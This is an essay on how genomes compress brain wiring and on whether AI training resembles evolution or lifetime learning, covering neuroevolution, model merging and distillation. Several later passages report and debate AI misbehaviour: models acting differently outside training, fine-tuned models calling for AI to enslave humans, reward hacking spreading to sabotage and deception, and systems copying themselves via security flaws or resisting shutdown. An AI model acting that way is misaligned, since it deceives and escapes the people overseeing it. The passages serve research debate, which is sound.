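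The violinist's genome therefore contains no list of her synapses, whether she had them at birth or gained them by practising. It has no room to list the position of every liver cell either, yet her liver grew much like anyone else's. A short rule can produce a very large structure. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. *Constructive connectomics* makes the same point about the mouse brain. Listing its connections naively would take about 10 terabytes, but that figure allows for a huge number of wirings that no growing brain could produce.

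### What a small genome can pass on

Zador calls the limit on the genome's capacity the genomic bottleneck. Evolution can pass on an innate ability only by compressing it into rules for wiring a brain. He suspects the bottleneck is an advantage, because rules compact enough to fit in the genome are likely to be general. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for example, have similar wiring although they do different jobs.

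The genome can encode quite elaborate behaviour despite its limited capacity. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador expects natural selection to favour innate abilities when an animal needs them soon after birth, and learning when the details change faster than the genome can evolve. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

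Shuvaev and colleagues tested how far a working skill could be compressed. Their main network recognised handwritten digits and had 636,010 adjustable numbers. A much smaller network served as its genome. Each neuron in the main network had a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark a real neuron's surface. The small network calculated the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels, so running it on every pair generated the whole main network.

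The team trained the main network briefly, then adjusted the small one to reproduce the trained weights more closely. The small network then generated a new main network. The team ran this cycle 500 times, then tested the newly generated main network without training it further.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
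| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on either task. Accuracy on the digits fell to that level when the team shuffled the generated weights, so it depended on how the small network had arranged them. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for networks whose connections form loops, with heavily compressed solutions performing as well as directly trained ones.

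On the photographs, the networks began with a higher score than networks with random starting weights but learned no faster, improving along the same curve. Starting with the rules for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes. The rules for photographs were more widely useful. A network for reading house numbers reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data when these rules generated just its first layer, compared with 4.8 when the team copied the original layer directly.

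The experiment shows that a small code can specify a working skill, but real genomes do not acquire their codes this way. The team fed the results of training back into the "genome" in every cycle, which they acknowledge is Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic. The highest compression that kept nearly perfect performance was about 3,570-fold, in a network for playing a video game, far below the half-million-fold gap in humans. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible code in their scheme grows much more slowly than the network it generates, so bigger networks might allow far more compression, though the team did not test any network close to the size of a brain.

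### Whether growth adds information

In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that a brain's information has to unfold through growth, which takes time and energy. He explains in a podcast interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, 2022) that describing a finished brain bit by bit would take a great deal of information, but describing how to grow one would take very little. He adds that nobody could work out the finished brain from the instructions without growing it. He compares the genome to a book that a cell cannot just open at page 255. To reach a particular passage, the cell might need 30 different proteins at once, an unlikely combination that depends on what happened earlier in growth.

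*Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”* concludes instead from the same gap that the brain's wiring should be far more repetitive than the number of synapses suggests. It cites work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, according to which nothing can be more complex than the program and data that define its construction.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different definitions of information. A short computer program can print a million digits of pi. The digits are no more complex than the program in Chaitin's sense, since the program completely describes them, but someone with only the program must still run it to learn the digits. Growth adds information in this second, practical sense.

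Chance and experience also add information in Chaitin's sense, because they supply data that the genome lacks. The cerebellum has about 50 billion neurons called granule cells, and Steven Byrnes, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), thinks each one receives a random selection of nearby signals. He notes that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells. If he is right, some of the violinist's wiring came from chance rather than from her genes or lessons.

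### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose that the genome encodes a generative model, meaning a compressed description from which a system can produce new examples of a type. They offer this as a better metaphor than a blueprint or a computer program. Stretches of DNA do not correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. And even genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions turn out differently, whereas a program suggests a fixed series of steps with a fixed result.

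They compare evolution and development to an autoencoder, an artificial network that learns to compress data, such as pictures of horses, into a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. The middle layer is too small to store the pictures in full, so the network has to capture what horses have in common. Its second half, the decoder, can then produce pictures of horses that never existed. In the analogy, evolution compresses the data, DNA is the narrow layer and development does the rebuilding. Unlike the network, each embryo has to build its decoder as it develops, because the cells that read the genome are themselves products of earlier reading.

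On this account, genes act together to make some outcomes more likely than others. Mitchell and Cheney use the biologist Conrad Waddington's 1957 picture of a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. Ropes attached to genes pull the landscape into shape from below. Each gene pulls in many places, where many other genes also pull. So the violinist has no gene for fast fingers, though many genes may each slightly affect how easily she acquires them.

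The autoencoder analogy is weakest when applied to evolution. An autoencoder learns by comparing each picture it rebuilds with the original, whereas evolution has no original to copy and depends on which organisms leave more offspring. Mitchell and Cheney accept that the two learn by different mechanisms and list as an open question how evolution identifies which parts of the code to change.

### Genes at work in the adult brain

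Neurons keep using the genome long after it has helped to build the brain. In 1986 Eric Kandel's laboratory at Columbia University studied connected pairs of neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, grown in a dish. One pulse of serotonin strengthened the connection for some minutes, while five pulses strengthened it for at least a day. Drugs that stopped the cells from copying genes into RNA, or from making proteins, blocked the lasting change but not the brief one. Similarly, mice that lack the Arc gene can form short-term memories but not lasting ones.

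Similarly, when the violinist practises, signals from active synapses reach the nuclei of her neurons and switch on certain genes. The neurons use the resulting proteins to strengthen or enlarge some of their synapses.

Practice changes which genes a musician's neurons use, but it does not change the sequences of those genes. Her memories are not stored in the genes either. Many of the same genes switch on whether she is learning a tune or a face, and the two memories differ in which synapses change.

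Genes also affect how readily synapses change. In 1999 Joe Tsien's laboratory at Princeton gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor that helps synapses detect when two neurons are active together. These mice did better than ordinary ones on several tests of learning and memory.

Other genes help time sensitive periods, the stages of life when experience has an unusually strong effect. Closing one eye of a young mouse normally makes its visual cortex respond more to the open eye, as in Hubel and Wiesel's kittens. In 1998 Takao Hensch and his colleagues found that this change did not occur in mice lacking one of the genes for making GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. Diazepam, a drug that strengthens the effect of GABA, restored the change.

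Genes influence what animals learn and how fast by making them sensitive to certain rewards, as Skinner and Edelman described. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) argue that the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a neighbouring region act as an inherited reward function for the rest of the brain. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells there can produce thirst, itching or nausea. A genome that makes water rewarding to a thirsty animal does not need to encode the way to the river, because the animal can learn it.

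Genes can directly make only some things rewarding. Byrnes points out that if a brain learns its concepts, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent any one of them. It could attach a reward to a sweet taste, whose signals arrive along a predictable route, but not to the idea of playing Bach well. On his account, the violinist's wish to do so has to develop through learning that builds on simpler rewards.

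### How much of the brain learns from scratch

Byrnes, who works on AI safety, estimates that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that its signals are no more useful to the animal than random ones until it has learned something. This portion includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions. The hypothalamus and brainstem do useful work from birth. The genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning, so Byrnes does not consider any of the brain a blank slate.

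His case rests partly on the uniformity of the cortex. Its areas handle vision, language and movement with much the same kind of tissue, which makes sense if they use similar learning methods on different inputs. Some children recover speech after losing the left hemisphere, which also suggests that cortex can take on new work. The granule cells support his case too if they mix their inputs at random, because the cells that receive their output would then have to learn how to make good use of it.

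Recent maps of the mouse brain also fit this division. Chen and Macosko report that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat a fairly small set of cell types many times, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a great variety of specialised ones. They credit Byrnes with inspiring their interpretation, so their agreement with him is not independent support. The maps do provide independent support, but they don't settle the matter, because similar cells could still have different inherited connections.

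Animals have innate abilities. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and mice that react to looming shapes. Byrnes argues that such abilities can come from the brainstem, where mice have a circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to one for running away. He objects that Zador treats innateness as a property of the whole brain.

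The hippocampus is a harder case for Byrnes, who counts it among the parts that learn from scratch. Zador cites evidence that a map of space appears there the first time young rats explore outside the nest. But being ready to form a map is different from already having a useful one, and Zador himself says that the scaffolding is innate while the particular maps are learned. He also cites monkeys that had never seen a face but preferred faces at first sight. That preference would count against Byrnes only if it came from the cortex and not from older structures beneath it.

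To refute Byrnes, researchers would need to show that the cortex produces useful behaviour it could not have learned. This is difficult because learning may begin in the womb, and by three months an infant has had about 4 million waking seconds of experience. It can also be unclear whether the behaviour occurs at all. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music can also make newborns stick out their tongues.

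The genome can still have a good deal of control over what a brain learns from scratch. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The rest of its brain could learn the species' typical song in full by trial and error, but the bird's genes would have set the standard that the song had to meet.

### How learning can steer evolution

Learning can influence the genome over many generations even though nobody inherits what a parent has learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and it is now called the Baldwin effect.

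Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated the effect with simulated organisms. Each had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of present and absent connections was useful. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct settings was no fitter than one with none, so selection could not favor partial solutions, and the complete one had to arise by chance.

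Each connection had a gene with three versions. One made the connection present, one made it absent, and the third made it a switch that the organism could set during its life. Organisms tried random settings of their switches and stopped if they found the right combination. Those that found it sooner left more offspring.

Suppose an organism inherits ten fixed settings and ten switches it can flip. The chance that all ten fixed settings are right is 1 in 1,024. If they are, only 1,024 combinations of the switches remain, and 1,000 random tries give the organism a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one. With 11 correct settings and nine switches, the chance rises to 86 per cent, so selection can favour each additional correct setting.

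Hinton and Nowlan's population found the solution after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never found it. Correct settings spread through the genes although no organism passed on the switch positions it had learned. Houghton (2024), who ran a similar simulation, explains that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless.

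Learning can also slow genetic change. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, there was little pressure to replace the last few switches, because an organism with two switches has only four combinations to try. Red'ko (2014), in *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution*, describes this more generally as the hiding effect. If learning brings organisms with good and bad genes to nearly the same ability, selection between them is weak. Red'ko found that genetic change could speed up if learning carried a fitness penalty, since organisms born closer to the solution then had a smaller penalty.

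Hinton and Nowlan also explain why inheriting a skill directly would be difficult even if the brain could send messages to the egg cells. Something would have to work backwards from the skill, through learning and development, to the genetic changes that would reproduce it. If Mitchell and Cheney are right, no stretch of DNA specifies a particular synapse, so there is no obvious place to record a change in one.

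The importance of the Baldwin effect in nature is uncertain. Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem, and they concede that the effect is of little interest where evolution can already advance by small, useful steps. Their organisms also had to recognise the right network when they found it. A real animal would need an inherited way of telling success from failure before its learning could guide evolution.

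## What corresponds to genotype and phenotype in an artificial mind

The violinist's genotype came almost entirely from one egg and one sperm. An artificial neural network has no starting cell, but it has training code, a layout of connections, weights and the outputs those weights produce. Researchers have treated different items on this list as the genotype, and their choice affects whether training looks more like evolution or more like practice.

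### Code, weights or a separate encoding

Byrnes treats the code as the genotype. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the human genome to the code repository used to train and run a Pac-Man agent. Training the agent corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the trained agent corresponds to the way an adult thinks and acts. On this view, the weights are part of the phenotype, like the synapses a violinist has changed through practice. Because engineers copy the code, change it and keep the versions that train well, Byrnes calls its development intelligent design and does not compare it to evolution.

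Training code can also evolve without an engineer editing each version. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, started with a 1,791-byte program that trains a small language model to write out the same program. A computer then runs what the model wrote, which trains the next model. Of the first model's 20 outputs, 14 were exact copies, and the errors in the rest broke the program. Hintze then added comments, which the model copies but the computer ignores. One offspring had a misspelled word in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited it. Each generation trains its weights from scratch, so only the text of the program passes on.

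Other researchers treat the weights as the genotype and behaviour as the phenotype. *Prediction of neural network performance by phenotypic modeling* (2019) measures the difference between two networks both ways. The genotypic distance compares their lists of weights, and the phenotypic distance compares their outputs for the same inputs, such as the commands each would send to a robot. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs, so the genotypic distance can be above zero when the phenotypic distance is zero.

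In neuroevolution, the genotype is often a separate code from which a program builds the network. In *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (Baxter, 2025; first printed in 1992), each genotype was a string of binary digits. Three digits for each possible connection determined whether it existed, whether learning could change it and, if not, whether it was positive or negative. Four more digits set the learning rule, so a network of five units needed 3 × 5² + 4 = 79 digits. The program favoured strings whose networks learned well, recombined them and flipped about one digit in a hundred. It reset the learnable connections to random values before each task, so nothing a network had learned reached its offspring.

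| Genotype | Phenotype | Source of variation | Basis of selection | Does learning pass on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training code | Trained weights and behaviour | Engineers' edits, or copying errors as in Hintze's program | How well the trained model performs | No, if each model starts from random weights |
| Weights | Behaviour | Fine-tuning, merging or random changes | Test scores, sales, users' choices | Yes for training; no for anything that stays in a conversation |
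| Separate encoding | The network it builds | Mutation and recombination | The network's score | Only if a program writes it back into the code |

If the genotype is what offspring receive, as it was for Johannsen, then what counts as an artificial mind's genotype depends on what people or programs copy. The code is the better candidate when a laboratory reuses its methods but trains every model from scratch, and the weights are better when people download a trained model and modify it. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* points out that many simple evolutionary programs have no separate genotype and phenotype. A program that evolves a string to match a target, for example, copies and scores the same string.

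### Qwen3 from pretraining to replacement

Qwen3 is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, some with freely downloadable weights. According to Hintze, Alibaba pretrained one of the smallest, the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training began with general text, then moved on to text with more reasoning and finally to long documents. It took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, based on a common estimate of six per weight per token. This training was a lifetime of learning if the code is the genotype, or the slow construction of a first ancestor if the weights are.

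Pretraining also passes on what people have learned. *Instrumental succession* likens it to Lamarckian inheritance, because the expressions people use most often appear most often in the text and so become part of the model. If the violinist published her advice on fingering, a model could learn it from the text, as her daughter could from lessons.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Hintze fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base to write out a particular program on request. A copy of the fine-tuned file contains the new ability in full, whereas nobody can copy a violinist's brain to reproduce the skill learned over a lifetime.

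Developers can also merge two fine-tuned models with a common ancestor by combining their weights. Public repositories now hold millions of models, most descended from a few originals by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares merging to sexual reproduction. In Gilestro's experiments, training a child model on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents. Combining specialists so that each kept its strongest contribution worked much better, and some merged language models outperformed every parent. Merging failed between lineages that had learned conflicting conventions. Merging makes sense as recombination only if the weights are the genotype, because animals don't reproduce by combining adult brains.

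Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Alibaba used it to make the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B from larger Qwen3 models. Hintze tested how much of a parent model's ability a child model retains when it starts from random weights and learns only from the parent's output. After two billion tokens, the child's margin over guessing on a set of benchmarks was about a third of its parent's. If guessing scored 25 per cent and the parent 55, such a child would score 35. The child lost more of the facts in which its parent had lower confidence.

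Gilestro shows that repeated training on a parent's output behaves like genetic drift. Suppose each model learns from 200 samples of its parent's output and reproduces the frequencies it finds. Diversity, measured as the chance that two samples differ, then falls on average by one part in 200 per generation, and about 61 per cent remains after 100 generations. Adding m samples of real data per generation stops the decline. If m is small compared with the number of inherited samples, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data, so one real sample per generation preserves two thirds of it and ten preserve 95 per cent. Protecting a particular rare fact takes much more real data. A fact that appears once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000.

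Alibaba has since released newer models, including Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. A developer can build a successor from the old weights or train it from scratch. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope described training from scratch as the usual practice. A successor trained this way inherits code, data and methods but not weights. The old model need not die out, because anyone who kept its weights can run it again years later.

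### How acquired characteristics pass on

Artificial systems can avoid the obstacle that keeps the violinist's skill out of her egg cells. *Lamarckian Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) explains that Lamarckian inheritance works when a program can translate in both directions between genotype and phenotype. If the genotype is a list of weights, writing a learned weight back into it takes one step. With a compact encoding, the program would have to find a code that produces the learned weights, which is the problem Hinton and Nowlan described for egg cells.

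Some systems pass on learned weights separately from the genotype. In *Epigenetic evolution of deep convolutional models* (2021), the genotype is a network's pattern of connections without weights, and the phenotype is the same network with them. Mating uses only the genotypes, but the offspring also receive their parents' trained weights unchanged. The phenotype is therefore inherited too, so the two labels no longer distinguish what is inherited from what is not.

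Inheriting what a parent learned is not always an advantage. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) compared networks that discarded their learned weights after each trial with networks that wrote them back into the genotype. Both performed about equally well, apparently because most of the benefit came from learning during the trial. In simulations for *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, Lamarckian agents did best when the penalty for learning was small or the environment changed quickly, but the penalty became a burden when the environment changed slowly.

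Training changes a language model's weights, but they usually stay fixed while people talk to it, so anything it learns during a conversation remains in the text of that conversation. A new conversation starts without that text unless a developer has saved it or trained the model on it.

Exact copying also makes evolution harder to sustain. In another of Hintze's experiments, small networks carried instructions for copying and mutating their own weights. Most mutations that affected those instructions broke them, so networks that mutated less left more working offspring. In twelve populations, a change independently disabled the mutation step by turning the rest of its line of code into a comment. Children were then identical to their parents, so the populations stopped evolving. Hintze suggests that a model could instead copy its weights and fine-tune the copy on a set of texts that it also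 inherits and varies, but did not test this. Copied weights meet Maynard Smith's requirements for multiplication and heredity very well but lack a source of variation.

### Whether training resembles evolution or a lifetime of learning

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) compares training to evolution and a trained model to an evolved organism. Natural selection favoured human brains that led to more descendants, but people pursue other things, such as sweet food and friendship, and use contraception. Training might similarly produce a model with a goal that only correlated with good scores during training. The model would behave well in training, then act differently in situations where its goal conflicted with what the trainers intended.

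Byrnes thinks this comparison describes an unlikely way to build an artificial general intelligence. It requires an automated search that produces most of the design, and a finished product that can think without the search still running. He argues that automated search suits algorithms that need little computation to run but are too complicated for people to design, such as one that recognises a truck in a photograph. Learning algorithms need a lot of computation but are based on fairly simple principles, so he expects people to write them. That would put engineers in the place of evolution and training in the place of the violinist's practice.

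That argument works well for learning rules such as gradient descent, which people wrote. It is less decisive for the skills and goals in a trained language model, because nobody wrote those, and developers often cannot explain how the weights produce them. A defender of Hubinger's comparison needs only the point about skills and goals.

Pope objects that evolution and AI training distribute their optimization differently. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, and natural selection then acts once on the genes. Death erases what the brain learned, except what culture passes on. AI developers use most of their computing power to adjust one model directly, rather than training for billions of steps, discarding the result and keeping only a small change to the starting settings.

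Pope also disputes what human history shows about goals. On the evolutionary reading, our ancestors' brains trained in one environment, and modern people use those brains in another. Pope replies that the ancestral and modern cases are two separate training runs. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to want it because it tastes good, and someone who never encountered it would have no such desire. Her wants depend on the rewards she receives, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a trained model's goals to change drastically when its circumstances do. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution has no goals, so people cannot literally have failed to adopt them.

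This last point is correct but barely weakens the comparison, which can refer to what selection favoured without supposing that evolution wanted anything. A more important problem for the learning analogy is that learning also produces unwanted goals. A music pupil whose teacher rewards only exam marks may learn to please examiners and lose interest in music. Byrnes himself expects that giving a system the right goals will be very difficult on either account.

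If training resembles evolution, a model's goals could be hidden by-products of its success in training, and tests in familiar conditions might miss them. If training resembles learning, the goals should depend closely on what the trainers reward and how the model interprets it, so a small change in training could change the goals a great deal.

Two findings from 2025 fit the second expectation better. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. Similar training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned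 to cheat on programming tasks also attempted sabotage and deception elsewhere. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread, although the model still cheated.

In both cases the trainers rewarded much the same behaviour but changed its apparent meaning, and the results differed. Natural selection has no counterpart to this, because nobody can change what a gene does by explaining why it is spreading. But the findings also support Hubinger's main warning, since training on one narrow task changed behaviour in ways the task did not require. Boudry argues for a third reading in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that much apparent deception arises because language models continue stories in the manner of the people who wrote their training text. A hostile answer could then come from a character the model is imitating rather than from a lasting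 goal.

### Selection by developers and markets

Training is only part of how today's models came about. Developers also compare models, release some and abandon others, and customers decide which ones spread. Many different models exist at once, and their successors inherit code or weights. Selection among models could therefore be evolution even if the training of each one is not.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this selection will favour selfish traits. Companies and armies compete, so they hand more decisions to the systems that perform best and copy those systems most. Systems that gain influence or make themselves hard to switch off will tend to spread more than others. "Selfish" here means that a trait helps its bearer spread at others' expense, as with a selfish gene, and implies nothing about feelings.

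The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection produces selfishness only under certain conditions. Wolves competed for themselves, but people decided which dogs could breed and got rid of those that attacked humans. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication by this control over reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. Developers and customers currently prefer helpful, obedient models. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

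In a small experiment, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) show that a market can change a trait nobody set out to change. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. Each copy began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When one went bankrupt, a slightly rewritten version of a profitable competitor's prompt replaced its own. The prompt was therefore the genotype, and the weights were part of the fixed environment.

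One version of the market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Another version did not fine errors but charged one unit for each token the model produced. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell to 10 per cent, because these agents need to write out their working to get the sums right. In a control version that replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67 per cent. That change was not statistically significant, but rewriting prompts may by itself have favoured longer working.

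The agents never learned the payment rules or their results, so none of them could have planned the change. This supports Hendrycks's view that competition can shape AI systems without anyone intending the outcome. It does not show that markets favour selfishness, and real customers would soon notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The danger is greater with traits that customers cannot easily see. Pilgrim and colleagues cite 2025 work by El and Zou in which agents fine-tuned to win an audience's approval also showed more harmful behaviour.

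### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry, a leading proponent of Darwinian neurodynamics, used the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the standard for selection and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without that control.

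*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives reasons to doubt that domestication offers much reassurance about AI. Farmers bred cattle for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helped the animals escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and avoid control. Imperfect attempts to stop AI systems from reproducing would also favour the variants best able to get around them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

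Boudry answers that greater ability does not bring a wish to dominate. Chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He also examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Müller's team regards it as a step towards open-ended evolution, but Boudry considers it breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents produce offspring. It would still be breeding if many people with different aims did the selecting, just as countless owners produced the varieties of dog. If some systems went feral, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

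The chess example is weak, because a chess program can act only on a chessboard. A better test would be a system that can write code, copy files and influence the people who assess it. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders of complex AI can test only its phenotype, and so may miss rare failures. Boudry's breeders can remove a trait only if they notice it. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses. A run of 10,000 tests has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, but a million daily uses would produce about ten failures.

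Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines, in one case by exploiting security flaws. This shows that one barrier to an ecosystem scenario has weakened. But Hintze's results suggest that copying alone is not enough for evolution, because selection cannot act on identical files. A feral population would need a source of heritable differences, such as fine-tuning or changes to its prompts and code.

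AI systems might produce variation deliberately. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the term "agent-directed evolution" for a process in which agents produce variants of themselves, evaluate them and decide how many to try. The paper notes a resemblance to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, when about 10,000 agents shared findings and built on promising attempts. In that case, the attempts at a proof formed the lineage, and the agents did not have to reproduce.

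In Lo and Zhao's model, agents that learn well adapt faster when they also direct their own search, but they may direct it at the wrong target. Suppose one of two actions succeeds in 70 per cent of generations and the other in the remaining 30. A population grows fastest in the long run if 70 per cent of its members choose the first action. If the agents' test wrongly rewards an even split, they move towards 50 per cent, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. At 50 per cent, the population grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could. Selection by real results can eventually correct this, but perhaps slowly.

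To prevent uncontrolled evolution, people have to decide when a system is too close to it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing a system's capacity to evolve as well as its abilities and biases. They would examine the whole setup around a model, which matters because Pilgrim's agents evolved through changes to their prompts while their weights stayed the same.

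## What selection and training each contribute to building artificial minds

Engineers can develop an artificial network through selection, training, or both. The choice affects how much computation they need and how much they can find out about the resulting network.

### One round of breeding and one step of training

In a standard test for neuroevolution, a network has to balance two poles hinged to the top of a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. *Learning and evolution* (Pagliuca, 2023) describes a typical round, in which a program copies each parent network, changes some of the copy's weights at random, and runs both networks from eight starting positions. The program scores each network by how long the poles stay up, keeps the better half of the combined group as the next parents, and deletes the rest.

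A step of gradient descent needs only one network and an example with a known right answer. The program works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error. This backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as running the example forwards.

Suppose the network has a million weights. A trial on the cart gives the breeding program a single score for all of them together. The backward pass calculates a slope for each weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. Finding those slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a million extra runs.

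Evolution strategies, which change all the weights at random and estimate the gradient from the scores, do not escape this cost. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error to expect in the estimate if the score changes in a straight line over small distances:

squared error ÷ squared length of the true gradient = (d + 1) / N

Here d is the number of weights in a layer, and N is the number of random directions tried, each forwards and backwards. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer has about 16.8 million weights. With 30 directions, the squared error is about 560,000 times the squared length of the gradient. Making the two equal would take nearly 17 million directions.

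Breeding has the advantage of needing only a score, whereas the backward pass works only if every step from the weights to the score responds smoothly to small changes. The probability that a language model gives to the right next word meets this condition, but whether a program it writes passes a test does not, because a slight change in the weights usually leaves the result the same and occasionally reverses it.

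Reinforcement learning can use gradient descent even when the score has no slope, and it doesn't require breeding models. The model produces several answers, a checker scores them, and the training program makes the better ones more probable. Gradient descent works here because those probabilities change smoothly with the weights.

Breeding has its clearest advantage when the network has no useful gradients, or when the score depends on more than one output. As an example of the first case, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model whose weights were all whole numbers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy because the score depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about what it knows.

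### Spelling out a network or growing it

In a direct encoding, each weight has its own gene. For the cart problem, Pagliuca uses genes that are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which the program converts to weights between −8 and 8, so a gene of 200 gives a weight of about 4.5. Evolution can adjust any weight without changing the others. But 100 neurons that all connect to each other need 10,000 genes, and 1,000 neurons need a million. If the network needs the same small circuit in 50 places, the circuit has to evolve separately in each one.

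With a developmental encoding, evolution acts on a short program that grows the network. In 1990 Hiroaki Kitano evolved rules that each replace one symbol with a two-by-two block of symbols. Five rounds of replacement turn a single symbol into a 32-by-32 grid, enough to specify 1,024 possible connections. Frédéric Gruau later evolved instructions for dividing cells. One of the resulting programs could repeat itself to grow networks of any size that tell whether a row of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. With a direct encoding, a network of each size would have to be evolved separately.

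When a genome encodes rules that generate a pattern of connections, changing one rule alters many connections, which makes exceptions hard to evolve. In 2011, Jeff Clune and colleagues compared this indirect encoding with direct encoding, which specifies each connection separately, on problems that ranged from very regular to irregular. Indirect encoding did better on regular problems but lost its lead as irregularity increased. Starting with indirect encoding and then switching to direct encoding often worked better than using either alone.

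Baxter evolved networks whose genes also set their learning rule. The networks had to learn the four possible functions from one yes-or-no input to one yes-or-no output. Four of his five runs produced a perfect learner, the fastest in 35 generations. All five arrived at Hebb's rule for changing connections, although nobody had programmed a preference for it. But the task was tiny, and only 16 learning rules were available.

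### Evolution strategies for language models

Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived interest in evolution strategies in 2017. Using 1,440 processor cores, they trained a simulated human figure to walk in ten minutes. On Atari games, their method was competitive with gradient-based reinforcement learning after an hour, although it needed several times as much data. It ran quickly because each processor could recreate the others' random changes to the weights from a shared list of starting numbers, so the processors exchanged only scores instead of millions of weights.

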